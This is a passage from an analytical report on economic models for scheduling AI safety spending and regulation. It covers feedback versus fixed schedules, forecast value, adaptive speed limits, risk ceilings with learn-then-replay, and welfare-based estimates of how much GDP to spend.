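The approximation fails where a developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do. Bostrom expects a leader's pause to end when a competitor catches up, but in the pacing equilibrium the competitor then slows down as well. Rivals can also respond by speeding up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback for the winner, and participants who fell behind took more risks. The setback affected only the winner, unlike a catastrophe that would hit everyone, but the result is a reason to doubt that a rival's finishing date stays fixed when another developer changes speed.

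## Schedules that respond to news, and promises made before the facts are known

A planner can fix a schedule today, setting the effort for every future date, or adopt a feedback policy, a rule that sets effort according to what the planner has learned so far. Most spending paths in the earlier models are fixed schedules. The advantage of a feedback policy over a fixed schedule depends on what kind of news arrives, and some news makes no difference.

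### What a fixed schedule already allows for

Suppose the hazard is 50 percent a year in the fast world of the earlier example and 5 percent a year in the slow one. The two worlds are again equally likely, so the planner's estimate of the hazard starts at 27.5 percent. The chance that three years pass without AI is 22 percent in the fast world and 86 percent in the slow one. If that happens, the probability of the fast world falls from 50 percent to 0.22/(0.22 + 0.86), or 21 percent, and the estimated hazard falls to about 14 percent.

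The planner doesn't need to revise its schedule now. It could have worked out the 14 percent on the first day, because the spending planned for year three happens only if AI hasn't arrived by then. The survival probability S(t) averages over both worlds, so a schedule based on it already includes the lower estimate.

The fixed-fund model illustrates this (the calculations are original). With 8.5 percent interest and η at 0.3, the funder starts by spending about 8.5 percent of the fund a year, which matches the interest rate only by coincidence. Spending falls by 40 percent over three years and starts to rise again after five and a half. If the funder solves the problem again in year three, every remaining survival probability is larger by the same factor, 1/S(3), so the best way to divide the remaining money doesn't change. A funder who mistakenly treated the initial 27.5 percent hazard rate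 as permanent would start by spending 36 percent a year and regret it later.

A feedback policy does better than a fixed schedule only when the planner learns something besides the fact that AI hasn't arrived. METR's November measurement was news of this kind, and a failed research programme or a fire alarm for AGI would be too. If the funder in the example learned on the first day which world it was in, it would spend 68 percent of the fund a year in the fast world and 3.5 percent in the slow one. Its expected research would rise by half in the fast world but by only 0.5 percent in the slow one, where the original schedule was already nearly right. The average gain is 4 percent, because most of the expected research comes from the slow world. A goal with a ceiling, such as the probability of success, could give the fast world more weight.

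### Keeping money back for a signal

News is useful only to a planner who can still act on it. Money in the fund therefore has option value, which is the planner's gain from being able to decide later.

In a made-up example, a funder has two years to spend a fund that earns no interest. There are two research approaches, one of which will turn out to be worthless, and the funder can't yet tell which. With η at 0.5 and the first year's money divided equally between them, the expected amount of useful research is

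√(x/2) + (1 − q)·√(1 − x)

where x is the share of the fund spent in the first year and q is the chance that AI arrives before the second year's work. This formula assumes that a signal after one year identifies the right approach. Without a signal, the funder has to divide the second year's money too, and the last term becomes (1 − q)·√((1 − x)/2).

| Chance that AI arrives first | Share to keep back, no signal | Share to keep back, signal expected | Gain from the signal |
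|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 62% | 20% |
| 20% | 39% | 56% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 10% |

The extra saving is risky because AI could arrive before the signal. In the middle row, if that happens, the funder who waited for the signal has 15 percent less useful research than one who didn't expect a signal.

Most of the gain doesn't depend on that gamble, though. A funder who saves only 39 percent but follows the signal when it comes still gets 16 of the 18 percentage points, because it can redirect money it already planned to spend in the second year. Committing that money to particular projects in the first year would lose far more than misjudging how much to save.

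### What a better forecast is worth

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, from December 2022, Cook used the two models he had built with Corlouer to estimate the value of better forecasts. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, with the Metaculus forecast of the time, which had a median of 2039. A funder is almost certain of one forecast, becomes almost certain of the other and switches to the schedule that is best for it. The gain is the increase in the discounted probability of success, judged by the new forecast. These are his figures for a problem of medium difficulty:

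| Change of mind | With the old schedule | With the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Main model, short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity model, medium to short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity model, short to medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

Cook's summary differs from the worked figures for the main model, listing a 40 percent gain for moving from medium to short timelines and 20 percent for the reverse. The two directions are probably swapped in the summary. His discussion agrees with the worked figures, since he finds the largest gains among people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, especially if the problem is hard. In the fixed-fund model, too, spending too fast is a worse mistake than spending too slowly.

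Small changes in credence are worth very little. Cook found almost no gain when a funder's credence in the short forecast moved by less than 10 percentage points, and very little from moving between 40 and 60 percent. We would expect this from calculus, because the loss from an error near the best schedule grows with the square of the error, so a change half as large is worth only about a quarter as much.

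These results favour forecasting work that could overturn a confident view over work that refines a balanced one. A funder deciding whether to pay for such work must also multiply the gain by the chance that the work changes the funder's mind. Cook thought the figures for moving to short timelines were probably too low, because the rest of the field was spending too slowly even for medium timelines, leaving more good opportunities for a funder who sped up.

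### Planning across a wide range of dates

Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* argues that it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to clear. He expects it to last until the technology is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He also warns policymakers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. If a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't plan as though it won't, even if experts think it probably won't.

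Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, and suspects that some of them are betting on short timelines rather than just hedging. His example of a long project is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the control models' notation, he multiplies the payoff by S(5).

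He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Founding a research field or training students can do several times as much good as the next best option, which easily outweighs a 20 percent loss.

The argument depends on the forecast, however. At the constant hazard of 38 to 92 percent a year implied by the AI Futures Project's November forecast, S(5), the probability that arrival takes more than five years, is between 15 and 1 percent, and few books are good enough to be worth writing at those odds. Ord thinks a later date is more likely, but he told Wiblin in the summer that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

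One reply to the essay accepts broad timelines but argues that most people should still concentrate on the early dates. The commenter gives a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. The commenter argues that early arrival is more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to be useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

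That last claim matters most for a schedule, because if it is right, a planner who prepares for early AI gives up little in the other cases. It seems plausible for technical research on current systems, but much less so for building a field, where training people is slow and skipping it is hard to make up for later. Ord's point that the leading companies and politics may be different by 2035 also counts against the claim, since plans tailored to today's companies may be useless by then.

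### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Besides not knowing the date, planners may not know how dangerous a technology is, and one way to find out is to use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. In their model, development and deployment can't be reversed, and waiting delays the benefits.

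A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm may gain more than society if it is good or suffer less if it is bad. The firm may also know more than the regulator, who does not know what the firm has learned. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. It forbids the firm to go faster than that but doesn't penalize it for going slower. The limit is a feedback policy because it changes whenever the regulator learns something.

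To illustrate the limit with an original example, suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe. In each of two years, full deployment is worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −20 if it isn't, and everyone will know which by the second year. Deploying at once is worth 2 × (7 − 6), or 2. Waiting a year is worth 7, because society can then choose not to deploy if the technology is unsafe. But a firm that suffers only a quarter of the harm would deploy at once, because it expects 11 from doing so and 7 from waiting. The right limit therefore allows no deployment in the first year and is lifted in the second if the technology has turned out to be safe.

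The proof that no rule has a better worst case starts with a firm that has no information the regulator lacks. In that case, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the limit, either because it has had bad news or because it wants to be able to stop if bad news comes. The firm cares less about harm, relative to benefits, than society does, so any caution that is worthwhile for the firm is at least as worthwhile for society.

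Other rules can match this guarantee, but if the technology has a finite number of levels, only the speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where it could switch to a clearly better rule. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change will act on that expectation. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, reached a similar result for quotas. It also showed that rules without the best worst-case guarantee can do very badly when the firm learns in an unfavourable way.

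The result still holds if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one over time. Waiting then has a second benefit, and the regulator recalculates the limit to include it. This version takes the rate of safety work as given, so it can't be used to work out how much effort to put into that work. The model also has only one firm, which leaves out the rivals that make a real speed limit hard to keep.

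### Two promises and an unknown productivity

A regulator may have to make promises before it has any evidence to respond to. The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on the existential risk that each AI company may create, for example 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. It acknowledges that this is high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Regulators also want to limit delay, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

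The paper uses much the same takeoff model as Gan's work on dividing a laboratory's compute. The regulator promises to keep the catastrophe hazard for three companies together at or below 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the laboratory has at most 30 months.

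The two promises require a minimum productivity. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge has to cut the hazard by that factor, which takes 5.8 halvings. Even if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as it does with the usual 5 percent, because returns diminish. At the assumed productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all of them take 17.2. If productivity is lower, the work takes proportionally longer, so it fits into 30 months only if productivity is at least

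17.2 / 30 = 0.57

of the assumed value. Below that, no rule can keep both promises, whatever order the laboratory does things in. A stricter ceiling raises the minimum and a later deadline lowers it. If safety research might be almost useless, the regulator can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

### Learn first, then replay

The 0.57 is a lower bound, since a laboratory that spends 30 months only on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that keeps both promises. In "learn-then-replay", the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year while capability stays constant. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly one year late.

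Growing compute makes the second step possible. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. The full-speed path used half of the compute available at each stage, and the same amount is only an eighth of what the laboratory has a year later. In general, with a delay of τ,

x₀·e^(−Gτ)·K(τ + u) = x₀·K(u)

where x₀ is the research share at full speed, G is the growth rate of compute and K(u) is the stock of compute u months into the takeoff. A late laboratory that uses the smaller share on the left has exactly as much research compute as the full-speed laboratory had at the same stage. The remaining seven eighths can go to safety.

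This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. That is 21 percent above the lower bound of 0.57, mainly because the bound includes only the danger of operating the final model, while the replay also has to cover the equally large danger of building it. Nobody knows whether some other policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

With productivity at 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent under learn-then-replay, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of learn-then-replay, because the 75 percent figure assumes normal productivity. At half that productivity, full-speed development would carry a 93.5 percent risk.

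Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, even though they get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because compute and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end. By Gan's figures, the loss is still nearly twice what customers would have received in the first two years at full speed. If takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, customers wait until month 48 and lose 43 percent.

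The table shows how much less must be given up for the guarantee if the regulator can rule out low productivity. All three policies start with learning and then switch to replay.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Five-year services lost | Catastrophe probability at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
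| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% of compute to safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |

### When the rule responds to the wrong thing

A ceiling on the hazard is also a feedback policy, because when the hazard reaches it, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay below it and moves the freed compute to safety. Rules that fix the shares of compute are fixed schedules. Gan points out that fixed shares make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain, while a ceiling controls the monthly risk without settling the dates.

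The feedback rule isn't always safer, because a low monthly hazard can add up to more danger than a high one if it lasts long enough. Gan sets each rule to delay development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, then lowers the productivity. The ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. At a quarter, it also raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, while fixed minimum shares for customers and safety lower it by 15 points.

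That comparison rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. If the danger of the models stays fixed and safety research becomes half as productive, the ceiling reduces risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent but still misses the deadline by a wide margin. A hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months guarantees only that the total risk won't exceed 77 percent. Gan suggests that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the total directly.

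Both kinds of limit require someone to measure the hazard, but nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project admits that risk assessments are subjective and that companies would put pressure on the assessors. Shares of compute are easier to check, which is a good reason to use the fixed rule even where an ideal feedback rule would do better.

### Front-loading for a guarantee and for an average

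In Gan's other compute paper, the regulator minimised total risk. Its best schedule also gave safety the largest share at the start, but that share was a little over a third of compute, whereas learn-then-replay starts with all of it. Part of the difference arises because the earlier regulator could take at most 11.5 percent of customers' services during the takeoff, while learn-then-replay takes all of them.

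The rest comes from the guarantee to stay below the hazard ceiling, which has to hold in the worst case the regulator can't rule out, however unlikely that case is. A regulator might think productivity is probably normal, with only a small chance of being 0.69. If it weighed expected risk against the services customers lose, it would give the bad case little weight and could choose the plan with 7.5 months of learning. But an original calculation from Gan's equations shows that in the bad case this plan ends with a hazard 4.3 times the ceiling, which would break the guarantee.

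Gan compares year-long safety pauses that start at different points in the takeoff, after which the laboratory resumes the full-speed path where it left off. In this comparison, a planner who cares about average risk loses little by starting too early. If productivity is constant and knowledge lasts, an immediate pause lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. In the case mentioned earlier, where productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start is month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

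A guarantee leaves less room for error in timing: in that second case, even with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, it holds only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause fails because research is less productive then and too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive, and a later one fails because the hazard has already passed the ceiling. To meet the guarantee, the regulator must therefore act later than the date that minimises total risk. The case for doing all the safety work first depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it is lost while productivity stays constant, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, more than Gan assumes.

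Learn-then-replay is itself a fixed schedule, because the regulator commits to it without knowing the productivity and never revises it. A feedback version could lose far less in services. The first two plans in the table are identical for the first 7.5 months, when all compute goes to safety, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting that long to choose between them. If it could establish by then that productivity was at least normal, it could start the replay early and reduce the loss of services from 13 to 4.1 percent. To do so, it would have to measure how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which Gan notes nobody has done.

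## How the choice of goal changes the schedule

A planner's goal can change the schedule as much as the forecast does. In Gan's model, a regulator facing the same technology would start a safety pause on one date to guarantee that risk stays under a ceiling, and on a different date to minimise the average risk. The table compares five goals.

| What the planner maximises | What counts | What it leaves out | Who uses it |
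|---|---|---|---|
| Expected research when AI arrives | Every unit of research, equally | Whether the research is enough | The fixed-fund and field-size models |
| Probability of success | The chance that AI goes well | Degrees of success, other uses of money | Cook and Corlouer; Binder, who adds the chance of surviving the wait |
| Life-years of people now alive | Survival before and after the launch | Future generations | Bostrom |
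| Least hazard within a service budget | The chance of catastrophe | How much customers lose, as long as it is under the cap | Gan |
| Lifetime welfare | Consumption and survival, in one unit | Future generations, unless the modeller adds them | Jones |

Dickens's 2021 model mixes two of these, because it multiplies the chance of success by the value of the money left over.

### The same fund under different goals

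In an example made up for this report, a planner has a fund of 10 and can either spend it now or let it grow by 25 percent and spend 12.5 next year. Each unit of money buys one unit of research. AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of this year or the end of next year. If the planner waits and AI arrives this year, the planner will have bought no research.

| Goal | Spend now | Wait | Better choice |
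|---|---|---|---|
| Expected research | 10 | 6.25 | Spend now |
| Probability of success, if success needs 9 units | 100% | 50% | Spend now |
| Probability of success, if success needs 12 units | 0% | 50% | Wait |
| S-shaped success function centred on 12, steepness 1 | 12% | 31% | Wait |
| S-shaped success function centred on 12, steepness 0.3 | 35% | 28% | Spend now |

If success needs 12 units, the 10 units the planner could buy today are worth nothing. The planner therefore waits, accepting certain failure if AI comes this year in exchange for certain success if it comes next year. If success needs only 9 units, the planner can buy enough today, gains nothing from the extra money that waiting would bring, and has no reason to risk waiting.

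A planner who doesn't know whether the problem needs 9 units of research or 12 should spend now if 9 is more likely. If the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 units, each unit of research adds five percentage points to the chance of success. Spending now then gives a 50 percent chance and waiting gives 31 percent, the same ratio as for expected research. Maximising expected research is therefore equivalent to maximising the probability of success when all requirements within a range are equally likely and the planner can't do enough research to reach the top of that range.

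An S-shaped success function means the planner believes the requirement is probably close to some level. If that level is just out of reach today, a little more money can greatly improve the chance of success. Waiting halves the chance of being in time, so it is better here only if going from 10 to 12.5 units roughly doubles the chance of success. For a curve centred on 12, that requires a steepness above about 0.47. At that steepness, the chance of success climbs from 10 to 90 percent over about nine units. A flatter curve is nearly straight over the range the planner can reach, and favours spending now. This is why Cook and Corlouer found that a poor funder may save while a rich one spends.

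The S-shape doesn't necessarily mean money has increasing returns overall. In their tests, the discounted probability of success is 0.09 with a tenth of the standard fund, 0.32 with the standard fund and 0.67 with ten times as much. The first extra $3.6 billion adds 0.23 and the next $36 billion adds 0.35, so each dollar adds less as the fund grows. This is probably because the low returns exponents make the first dollars so productive.

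### What a society should pay to avoid extinction

None of those goals determines how large the fund should be, because that requires comparing safety with other things people want. Economists make this comparison by using welfare as the goal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a society should spend on the problem.

He starts from the value that American agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19 in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

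In the model, a representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. A one-time extinction risk D(x) follows at the end of a period of T years. (Jones writes δ, the letter used earlier for Binder's background risk.) The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − D(x))·β·V, with c + x = y

where u is the value of consumption, V is the value of the rest of life and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition to give the share of income s that should go to safety:

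s / (1 − s) = E · D · βV/(u′(c)·c)

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last factor is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for E, 1 percent for D and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 1.8 percent.

For the full calculation he needs to say how spending reduces risk. His formula can be written as

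D = D₀·[1 − φ + φ·(1 − ξ)^(s·T)]

where D₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one whole year's GDP would eliminate. He solves the model once with baseline values, then ten million times with values drawn at random. In these simulations, every value within an input's range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
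|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, D₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that spending could remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that removed by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk is realised, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. The best level is 16.9 percent with five years left and 10.2 percent with twenty, because a society with more time can spread the effort out.

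In the simulations, the best share of GDP to spend each year averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly those in which the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most scenarios, even for people who care nothing about future generations. If they also care about one future generation of the same size as the present one, the average rises to 18.4 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that even low-probability catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety.

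### A problem with the units

Jones's percentages fail a simple check that is original to this report. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the risk formula includes ten years of spending but the other side of the comparison includes only one year of lost consumption. Jones's published results for 5, 10 and 20 years can all be reproduced with this mismatch. If lost consumption is counted in every year, the best baseline spending is zero, because the first dollar yields only 42 cents' worth of survival. With Jones's ranges, spending would then be justified in roughly 15 percent of simulations.

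Jones's claim that selfish people facing a 1 percent risk should spend so much looks wrong, but large spending is still easy to justify on other common assumptions. In the corrected version, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 2.4 percent. The best share is 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though not necessarily within ten years. If people also value one future generation, the best share is 4.9 percent of GDP even at the baseline risk.

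A best share of zero wouldn't be a reason to close today's safety field either. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), while Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little over $1 billion in 2026. Jones's formula gives the first billion about the same effect as the hundredth, but with a returns exponent η below 1, the first would achieve far more than the hundredth.

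The value of life also helps in judging Gan's service budget. Gan's regulator doesn't have to set a value on reducing risk, but the cap implies one. At the best constant shares under the 11.5 percent cap, giving up another 1 percent of services during the takeoff would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1.1 percentage points (an original calculation from Gan's figures). That 1 percent is less than a week's worth of services, while at $10 million per life, a one-point reduction in risk is worth almost two years of consumption. A planner with a welfare goal would therefore probably give up much more service than Gan's cap allows.

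### Growth against survival

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones considers the benefits of AI as well as the danger, and asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, society runs an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. It should stop when

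v(c) = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 in the United States today. With these numbers, society should run the AI until it reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so society runs the AI for 40 years, and consumption grows 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's level, and society stops after four and a half years at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society never starts the AI at any γ he tested.

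His second model offers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, with all the extinction risk at the start. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI also halves ordinary mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
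|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or more, there is an upper limit to how much consumption can improve life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because both the gain and the possible loss are counted in years of life. Bostrom's planner tolerates high risk for the same reason, since it stands to gain more than a thousand years of life.

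Risk aversion is also why safety effort rises over time in growth models, unlike in Gan's model. If γ is 2 and consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 13 years of consumption, so a richer society should spend a larger share of its income on safety.

Welfare models assume that somebody makes this choice for everyone. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman, who objects to treating existential risk policy as a collective decision based on people's trade-offs between consumption and danger. Jones acknowledged part of the problem when he told Gilson that AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever the others do. His results are better read as what a society should want than as a forecast of what it will spend.

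### Three meanings of the discount rate

Most of these goals include a discount rate, but it can stand for different things. The differences often don't matter for a funder with a fixed fund and no influence over when AI arrives, but in other models they can reverse the advice.

The first meaning is a background catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that would make the safety work pointless. As in the fixed-fund model, this risk means the funder should spend sooner. One reader of Cook and Corlouer thought their rate of 2 percent a year was far too high for existential risks other than AI. That rate implies a 79 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. Cook and Corlouer also include unknown dangers and disasters short of extinction, but the figure still looks high.

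The second meaning is that somebody else may solve the problem first. Cook and Corlouer allow this reading but admit that it has problems. Suppose others solve the whole problem at a constant rate q, independently of the funder. The overall chance of success is then

U = ∫ p(t)·[1 − e^(−q·t)·(1 − Q(R(t)))] dt

This formula is original. The funder can affect only ∫ p(t)·e^(−q·t)·Q(R(t)) dt, which is the usual objective with q as the discount rate. The best schedule is therefore the same as for a background catastrophe, but the overall chance of success is very different. If AI arrives in 20 years, the funder's own work has a 50 percent chance of being enough and q is 2 percent a year, that chance is 34 percent under the first meaning of q and 66 percent under the second.

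The schedules differ if the funder can stop when others succeed and spend the remaining money elsewhere. Money saved for later is then not wasted, so the funder has much less reason to hurry. The schedules also differ if outside work contributes gradually, because that work may move the funder towards the steep part of the success curve or past it.

The third meaning is pure impatience, or caring less about something because it happens later. An impatient funder with money set aside for safety spends it sooner, as with a background catastrophe. But an impatient society that chooses between safety and consumption spends less on safety, because that spending reduces consumption now to protect life later. In Jones's 2025 model, raising the yearly discount rate from 1 to 3 percent lowers the baseline share from 15.8 to 13.6 percent. The corrected version gives the same figures if the risk is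 10 percent.

When the planner chooses the launch date, background risk and impatience can have opposite effects. Background risk makes Binder's planner launch sooner, while impatience usually delays the launch in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a six-month pause that reduces AI's yearly danger by 5 or 10 percent. The pause also delays the benefits of growth, so impatience makes it less attractive. It raises welfare only if risk aversion is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the reduction in danger is 10 percent.

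In Jones's 2023 paper, the effect of the discount rate reverses even more sharply, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. The discount rate has no effect in his first model, because all the risk and growth come at once. In the second, suppose AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If AI doesn't affect mortality, lowering the discount rate (net of births) from 1 percent to −0.45 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The birth rate stays fixed in this calculation, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster permanently, and a patient planner values all the additional people.

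### Whether one probability is enough

Maximizing the probability of success requires fewer value judgments than pursuing these welfare goals. If AI can have only two outcomes, and the date and the leftover money don't matter, every planner who prefers the good outcome should choose the schedule that makes it most likely, however risk-averse they are. They don't have to put a value on a life or on future generations. The goal also suits a donor who has already divided a budget among causes and only needs to schedule the part for AI. Cook and Corlouer recommend their model for that purpose.

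Success is hard to define. Cook and Corlouer let the user define it as avoiding an existential catastrophe, aligning AI with human values or preventing AI from causing vast suffering. These goals may need very different amounts of research, so two planners with the same forecast and model could disagree about whether to save.

Some outcomes lie between success and failure. Suppose that in the two-year example, 9 units of research are enough to prevent extinction and 12 are enough for a fully good outcome. Extinction is worth 0, survival without the full benefits is worth w, and a fully good outcome is worth 1. Spending now guarantees w, while waiting gives an even chance of 1 or 0. The planner should spend now if w is above one half and wait if it is below.

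A near miss could even be worse than extinction, for example if people partly succeed in giving AI their values and the result is enormous suffering. Then w is negative, and spending the fund now is worse than never spending it. Cook and Corlouer suggest replacing the probability of success with a value that depends on how prepared the funder is and when AI arrives. That would handle all these cases, but the planner would have to judge how good or bad each outcome is, which a single probability lets them avoid.
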